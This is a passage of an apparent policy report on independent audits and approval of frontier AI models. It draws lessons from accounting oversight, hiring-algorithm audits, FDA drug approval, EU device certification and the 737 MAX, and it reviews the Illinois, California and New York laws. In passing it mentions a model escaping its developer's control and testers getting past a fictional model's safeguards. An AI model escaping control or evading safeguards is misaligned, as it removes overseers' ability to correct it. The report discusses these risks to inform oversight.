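In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the board's structure was unconstitutional because its members had too much protection from dismissal, but it let the board continue, The Accountant reported. The SEC can now remove members at will. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of them and cut the board's budget and staff, according to Kramer. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision.

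The new board has begun to loosen some rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that the SEC approved amendments to the quality control standard in November and that the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026.

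Three auditors have sued to stop the PCAOB from investigating and disciplining them. Flook's *After Jarkesy, Three Auditor Suits Test the PCAOB's Enforcement Powers* connects the suits to a 2024 Supreme Court decision that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. One argument in the litigation is that Congress gave government power to a private body. The PCAOB replies in its *Memorandum in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) that it counts as part of the government for this purpose and that, even if it doesn't, the SEC supervises it closely enough.

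The Trump administration has sided with the board in court, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025). In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let one of the auditors sue anonymously, King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports, but the court did not decide the constitutional questions.

The dispute matters for the nonprofit AI board that Brundage and colleagues propose, because they want the government to approve its standards but leave it free to work as fast as a private company. If the courts rule against the accounting board, an AI board with the same structure could be challenged on the same grounds. If the accounting board wins because the SEC controls it closely, the AI board may have to give up some of that freedom. Close control could also let a new administration replace the AI board's members and soften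 its inspections.

### Audits of algorithms that the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, for example, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. However, the published figures might help a rejected candidate bring a discrimination claim.

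For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

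The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. The city relied mostly on complaints and had received only two, which is unsurprising because candidates rarely know that software has rejected them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters were misdirected.

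Most employers in New York never published an audit, so lenient auditors were not the main weakness there. Employers with the worst tools had the most reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, and randomly assigning auditors would not have fixed this. Companies have less room to exclude themselves when a law uses a measurable threshold, such as computing power, to decide who needs an audit.

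The European Union's Digital Services Act has such a threshold. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year if the European Commission has designated them as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors examine, among other things, how platforms handle illegal content and assess the risks of their recommendation algorithms. The fee may not depend on the result. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and the Act restricts the other services an auditor can sell to it. When an audit is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations.

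Large accounting firms wrote many of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. Some contain negative conclusions, so paying for an audit does not guarantee a clean report. A positive conclusion is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have judged the platform by the platform's own standard. Under the Commission's detailed rules, platforms give auditors the benchmarks they use to assess their own compliance. An auditor can easily verify that a platform has a complaints form, but has few established standards for deciding whether the platform has dealt adequately with a risk to elections, and may fall back on the platform's benchmark.

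The best test would be to compare the auditors' conclusions with independent findings about the same platforms, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. The Commission's investigations could supply some of those findings, but they are slow and cover only what it chooses to pursue. It issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, a year after the first audit reports.

### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

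Repeat business can also give auditors a reason to be honest. An auditor's signature is valuable only if other people trust it, and a firm with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk losing them all to please one. An auditor who has worked with a complicated business for years can also find problems that a newcomer would miss.

Duflo and colleagues note that reputation should work better in markets with few audit firms, and that even in Gujarat they found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more. But they add that recent US history suggests a few large firms do not maintain quality without public oversight. Andersen was one of the best-known names in accounting, and the risk to its reputation did not prevent the Enron audits.

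Reputation keeps auditors honest when the people who read an audit want the truth and eventually learn whether they got it. Investors want accurate accounts, and a bankruptcy exposes bad ones. In Gujarat, the plants needed only a document to file, and the regulator gave most reports little attention because it did not believe them.

When an AI developer chooses and pays its auditor, the audit could be rigorous or lax. A bank that plans to build on a model would want a reliable report, and would soon notice if the model made more mistakes than the auditor had found. A developer that needs a certificate to satisfy a law has less reason to pay for a thorough audit. An auditor could be careless about rare and severe dangers for years before anything happened to reveal it.

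### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

| Remedy | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The company must change auditors after a set time | Weak: Gujarat had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common |
| Random assignment | The company cannot choose its auditor | Good, but only as part of the Gujarat package |
| Pooled fees | The company does not pay its auditor directly | Good, but only as part of the same package, with a higher fee |
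| Accuracy pay | Auditors earn more when independent checks confirm their results | Some: reporting improved when it began in Gujarat |
| Public inspection of auditors | Someone outside the firm reviews or repeats its work | Good: back-checks in the Gujarat package, and the comparison of foreign company auditors |
| Liability and other penalties | Bad auditors pay damages or fines, or lose their licence | Weak alone: Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certificates |

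Rotation fails because an auditor who must leave one client still has to find another, and a reputation for leniency helps. Rotation may do more good in company auditing, where relationships last for decades, but each new auditor has to learn the business from scratch.

Penalties work only if someone discovers the bad audit. Gujarat's were severe on paper, but few auditors had reason to expect anyone to repeat their measurements. Large penalties are also hard to impose when there are very few firms. After Andersen's collapse only four large accounting firms remained, and a government would hesitate to close another. It would hesitate for the same reason if only three or four organizations could audit frontier AI models.

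Random assignment needs some adjustment for AI, because a draw among all auditors could send a specialist in AI deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Stein and colleagues suggest that an authority appoint firms from a pool according to their expertise. Appointments could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits, so that auditors have time to learn how a developer works.

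Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a regulator-run fund as sources that could pay for audits. They favour further study of insurers and regulators in particular, but recommend no single model because there is so little evidence. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they pay for losses. That reason is weaker for the largest disasters, because a policy normally limits how much the insurer must pay.

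Back-checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy for standard tests, because a second team can run the same questions and compare the scores. They are harder to apply to adequacy assessments, on which competent auditors may disagree. Accuracy pay has the same limitation, because it requires an independent measurement to compare the auditor's findings against, and many of the most important questions about AI don't have one yet.

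AI auditors depend on developers for access to models as well as fees. A developer may let auditors use its models for free, as OpenAI did when it gave credits for an inquiry into its own agents, and it usually controls who can examine its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could make them lose this access. Pooled fees and the financial independence rules in AI laws would not remove that pressure unless appointed auditors also had a legal right to examine the model.

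## What do drug, medical device and aircraft approval teach?

Some regulators already have the right of access that AI auditors lack, because a company that refuses to cooperate cannot sell its product. The United States regulates medicines and aircraft this way, and the European Union regulates medical devices this way. Under all three regimes, the manufacturer does most of the testing. Government scientists judge the results for medicines, private firms judge them for devices, and an aircraft manufacturer's own employees do much of the judging on the government's behalf.

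### Medicines and the FDA

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid antibiotic after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poisonous antifreeze ingredient, and more than 100 people died. The disaster led Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale, and since 1962 companies have also had to show that their drugs work. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, begins with the 1937 disaster.

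The company designs and pays for the trials. Before it gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA its animal results and trial plan, and the agency has 30 days to object. FDA's *Step 3*, an official guide to clinical research, describes three phases:

- **Phase 1** lasts several months and looks for a tolerable dose in 20 to 100 people. About 70% of drugs move on.
- **Phase 2** gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients for up to two years, mainly to learn more about side effects. About 33% move on.
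- **Phase 3** tests whether the drug works in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Between 25% and 30% move on.

Multiplied together, these rates mean that only 6% or 7% of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. The company then submits its results, and FDA specialists decide whether to approve the drug. They have traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, but under faster routes they accept fewer or shorter ones. Under some of these routes, they also accept an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour.

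*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees to speed up its work, and 9.9 months after 2012. Almost three-quarters of new drugs in the later period had some special status or expedited route, compared with about half in earlier decades.

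A company pays the FDA $4,600,753 to submit a drug application with clinical data in fiscal year 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The agency collected about $1.46 billion in drug fees in fiscal 2025, according to its *Five-Year Financial Plan*. It pools the fees, and a formula in the law sets their total, so the agency does not earn more by approving another drug. Applicants also cannot choose a more lenient agency for US approval, whereas the factories in Gujarat could choose more lenient auditors. Companies still have some influence, because the fee programme comes up for renewal every five years and the FDA consults them about its commitments.

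Even large trials miss some harms, and most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, MDedge reports. Rare or slow effects therefore appear only after the drug is on sale, so the FDA orders further studies. It attached at least one to 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved between 2009 and 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

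*Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of 222 drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety event. There were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind) and 59 safety announcements. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval (Medical Xpress, *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval*, 2017). Events were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved by an accelerated route or close to its deadline, which suggests that faster review leaves more safety problems to emerge after approval. However, a late warning does not prove that the review was careless. Nicholas Downing, one of the study's authors, told Brennan that the study could not show whether the FDA was finding the right number of problems.

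Of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 36 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. That count includes milder warnings, so it is not directly comparable with the 32%.

The painkiller Vioxx is the best-known failure of drug approval. The FDA approved it in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

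The FDA can also fail by being slow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the agency first approved three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates of thousands of deaths each year from delays to such drugs. The people who die waiting for a drug are hard to identify, so the agency gets more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for approving a good one late.

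### Medical devices and the PIP implants

In the EU, private organizations called notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. National governments appoint them, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, the design. Once it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU.

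The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP on the understanding that it used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time some 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

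Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the manufacturer's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. In February 2017, the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. It also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages.

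Schmitt lost her case in Germany a few months later. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to many of the women who had sued. So the certifier's liability for the same fraud depended partly on where a patient sued. A law on AI audits could avoid this by stating what an auditor must check and who can sue if the auditor fails to check it.

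The EU adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in April 2017. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. Manufacturers need better clinical evidence. National authorities and the European Commission jointly assess the notified bodies, which all had to apply for appointment again. Manufacturers also needed new certificates, even for devices they had sold for decades.

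This created a long queue. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for the others. A law that requires AI audits before there are enough qualified auditors could create a similar queue and put legislators under the same pressure to postpone it.

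### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell a new aircraft design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one. The manufacturer then runs ground and flight tests, and the FAA decides whether the evidence is sufficient. This process has historically taken years. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would speed it up for air taxis.

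The law lets the FAA appoint employees of the manufacturer to approve work on its behalf, and large manufacturers have a unit for this. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen. The members acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In 2019 the head of the FAA told the Senate that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the work itself.

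The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that it was pointing too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee published its report in September 2020 after an 18-month investigation. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also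 found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

A panel of aviation authorities from several countries had reached similar conclusions in October 2019. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA received the information in fragments. The agency knew too little about the system to assess it independently and had too few specialists. An advisory committee appointed by the US transportation secretary was less critical. In January 2020 it found that the FAA had followed its procedures, and it recommended keeping delegation, with improvements. Both findings can be true, because an agency can follow its procedures and still not understand the product.

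Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS. The FAA individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them risk fines. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

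The law also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that a reorganization had made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Company employees can supply technical knowledge that a regulator lacks, but depending on the company for a salary makes it hard for them to block its most important product.

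The heavy public involvement that Stein and colleagues found in aviation was missing for MCAS. *Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful and counts only two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the two MAX crashes because they happened abroad, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. It also predates the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people, though aircraft design did not cause that accident. Flying is still extremely safe, but pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation deserve much of the credit along with certification.

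### Which parts of the analogy hold for AI?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said that AI models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The White House later dropped the idea (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*). *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton still supports an approval system like the FDA's.

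Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers aviation as the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests and audits. He also complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation and asks for faster approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position.

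*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process in more detail. A developer would need permission before training a model above a threshold of computing power, and the application would describe the model's expected abilities and its security. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and what monitoring must continue.

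**Updates.** A pill keeps the same formula for decades, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. A review as long as the FDA's median of 9.9 months would take up most of that time. But a regulator could require approval without copying the FDA's timetable. Drug trials are slow because researchers must wait to see how patients respond, whereas evaluators can ask a model thousands of questions in a day.

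Frequent changes are a harder problem. KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026), an interview with former FDA official Brian Miller, discusses how the agency applies a 1976 framework for medical devices to software that learns and changes. The FDA can now approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so the manufacturer does not have to reapply for each one. This works when the manufacturer can predict the changes, but a developer may not know what a new round of training will do to a general-purpose model.

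The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of approving only the changes to an aircraft. The FAA certified it as a new version of a 1967 design, and a seemingly minor addition turned out to be deadly. An AI regulator that examined only what a developer described as new could make the same mistake.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, and an aircraft has limits on its speed, altitude and load. A general-purpose model has no such limits. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* rejects the comparison because "AI models are not drugs". American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which narrows the difference from medicine. But a doctor judges whether each of those uses is sensible, and nobody does that for most uses of a chatbot.

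Amodei's proposal reduces the problem by limiting tests to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. This is reasonable, but only for severe risks.

**Rare catastrophes.** If none of 3,000 patients taking a drug has a particular side effect, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. Aviation has a much stricter standard. Under FAA guidance, a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and from assumptions about how crews will respond, which were wrong in the case of MCAS.

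An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Sensors fail more or less at random, while attackers look for a request that gets past a model's safeguards. An evaluator can avoid estimating the chance of a catastrophe by testing whether the model is able to cause one. The strength of the safeguards matters less if the model cannot help design a pathogen, but if it can, approval depends on them, and there is no standard calculation for determining whether they are strong enough.

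Monitoring after release is also less reassuring for AI than for medicines. The first safety event for the drugs in Downing's study typically came after four years, by which time most AI models would be obsolete. AI developers can gather evidence faster, from millions of users. They can also withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own computers, but they cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

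Drug and aircraft regulators have had decades to develop their testing methods. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements for a safe AI model or reliable experiments to show that a model meets them. Brundage and colleagues judge that audits strong enough to rule out serious deception by a developer are not yet feasible. In a critique of OpenAI's regulatory proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that most of the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and assessors do not exist yet.

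Defenders of approval can reply that Congress did not wait for mature tests before regulating drugs either. It required evidence of safety in 1938, ten years before the British streptomycin trial that many historians consider the first modern randomized trial. But regulators could already test the 1937 antibiotic for poison. Approval makes most sense for AI where a comparable test exists. A regulator that required approval without one would have to rely on its own judgement.

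Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, expects any approval agency to use that judgement to favour some companies and punish others. But he considers the White House's informal pressure on developers in mid-2026 worse, because the FDA at least has an established process and must give technical grounds for its decisions.

Another objection is that approval binds only companies within a regulator's power. The FDA protects American patients by keeping a bad drug out of American pharmacies, but a criminal abroad can attack an American hospital with a foreign model that no one has approved in the United States. The investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, expected Chinese models to gain advanced hacking abilities within six months and wanted to strengthen American computer systems instead, according to Tech Policy Press. Better defences would help under any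 regime, but they do not make testing American models pointless, since attackers can use those too.

An AI regulator would also face the FAA's staffing problem, probably more severely. Few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model, and the developers can pay people with that experience far more than a government can. The regulator would be tempted to let a developer's employees run the tests and certify the results. If it did, it would need at least the protections that Congress added after the MAX crashes, and enough experts of its own to notice what those employees left out.

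## What do US state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers of frontier models to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires an outside auditor to check whether developers follow those rules. California plans to approve AI auditors, but no developer will have to hire one. No US state requires a developer to get approval before it releases a frontier model.

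### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, both laws require a published safety framework, assessments of catastrophic risk, and reports on new models and serious incidents. Neither law requires an audit. Each state's attorney general enforces its law.

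*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise on frontier models. Public bodies check the companies' claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required an outside auditor to check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety rules, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The attorney general would have received the results. Legislators removed the requirement before they passed SB 53.

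### Whom the Illinois law covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The Act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds an audit requirement.

A company needs an audit if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but they do not need a framework or an audit. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train one of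 the world's most capable models without an audit.

The Act is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
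- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Biased hiring decisions, privacy breaches and bad medical advice to individual patients fall outside this definition, so the audit overlaps little with the work of existing regulators. The Act also bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models, so Chicago could not require an audit of them like the one New York City introduced for hiring software.

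The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From then on, a large developer must file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The framework and annual audit requirements begin on January 1, 2028. A company that first meets both conditions after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may take some time to appear.

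### What the Illinois auditor does

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the Illinois Act on frameworks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year and publish a report with each new model. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The Act therefore covers models that a company never sells, which EU law largely leaves out.

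The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

The developer must provide all "materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the models, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to persuade the developer that a compliance audit required them.

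In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly did not require developers to change auditors or expressly limit the consulting work that auditors may sell them. It also did not create a body to repeat or inspect audits, although inspection is one of the remedies supported by good evidence. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with frontier safety specialists, but no state body has to confirm this before the audit starts.

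### Does Illinois test compliance or adequacy?

The Illinois audit tests compliance, not adequacy. It is also annual, so a developer can release several models between one audit and the next.

Larkfield, the fictional developer, promised a threat review every quarter and missed one. An Illinois auditor would have to decide whether this was a material deviation and, if so, report it. The auditor could also object that Larkfield's framework leaves out cyberattacks, because some cyberattacks fall within the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. In this respect the audit is stricter than a check of the company's own promises, since the law sets the topics the framework must cover. Testers got past the safeguards of Larkfield's model three times in 200 attempts, but that would count against the company only if its framework had set a lower limit.

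The Act does little to discourage developers from promising less to make the audit easier. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise, but they learn less if the promise was weak from the start.

The framework must also describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. These assessments could address adequacy, but the developer decides what to commission. The developer's report on a new model must state how much outside evaluators were involved, which could be very little.

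### Who sees the Illinois report, and what happens after a bad one?

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

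The emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The Act does not give them a right to see the full report on request, but the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit. The developer redacts the report after the auditor has finished, so no outsider has to review the redactions before publication, though the next year's auditor could check them.

Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur them by skipping the audit, violating its own framework, failing to publish a required document or making a misleading statement about its safety practices. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. AI Now Institute warned that large companies can treat fines of this kind as an expense. The attorney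 general cannot use the Act to block a release, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

Publicity may matter more than the fines. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could help regulators find problems and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to put less in writing.

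### California's offer of legal protection

California first considered rewarding developers for accepting outside checks. In March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. A developer could ask one to certify its model or application. If the product later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a defence against a claim for damages unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

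Protection from lawsuits would have given even a developer with poor safeguards a reason to seek an outside check. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought that AI changed too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. Hadfield and Clark make a similar case for private regulators.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, strongly criticizes the bill. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. Businesses would also have less reason to look for dangers in a certified product, because knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.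 The analysis also warns that competing certifiers might lower their standards.

Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of trial lawyers, argued that the reward was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it followed recognized standards, and the court can decide whether those standards were adequate. This is a strong objection. Without the reward, a careful company would still benefit from a thorough audit, and an injured person could still challenge a lax one.

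The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, also had a conflict of interest. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified to become certifiers and that it was one of them.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection in April 2025. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but the injured person could have overcome the presumption with evidence. The buyer of the self-driving software would have lost its protection altogether. The bill stalled in committee that May, according to Plural Policy.

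SB 813 returned in January 2026 with a different design, in which a new state body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, would have overseen the scheme (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). By July the bill no longer contained the presumption of due care. The commission would have had seven members and written two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for developers that wanted to show they did substantially more. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI (quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). Amendments on August 24 removed both the commission and its standards.

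### What California passed

Newsom signed the remaining version of SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the result a voluntary framework.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency, by January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and develop procedures for suspending or removing them. The law sets no separate date for the first designation. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and must show that they can assess the risks of AI, employ qualified people and manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result.

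Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, but it does not have to publish its findings about any model.

The law expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If the pedestrian's family sued, the company could present its audit and the family could show that the auditor had missed the danger. The trial lawyers said courts could already do something close to this, so the clause probably gives developers little extra reason to commission an audit.

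AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must pay a fee, supply information about themselves and avoid conflicts of interest. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate auditors and remove them. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

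Legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final summary mentions a ban only while the auditor is working on the audit. An auditor who hoped to work for the company would have a reason to be lenient, even if they didn't discuss the job until after the audit.

California will have two kinds of approval. Auditors will have to register to sell compliance audits, while designation as an IVO will be optional and will signal expertise in assessing risk. Neither approval creates demand for frontier audits, and an Illinois developer does not have to choose an auditor that has either one.

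### The case for and against the state laws

Supporters of the California bills argued that the state should decide who is fit to audit before it requires audits. The Assembly committee's staff reviewed several bills that had included audits and similarly concluded that the main obstacle was uncertainty about who could perform audits and to what standard. Fathom (2026) describes independent verification organizations (IVOs) as expert-led bodies that can verify whether AI systems meet safety standards.

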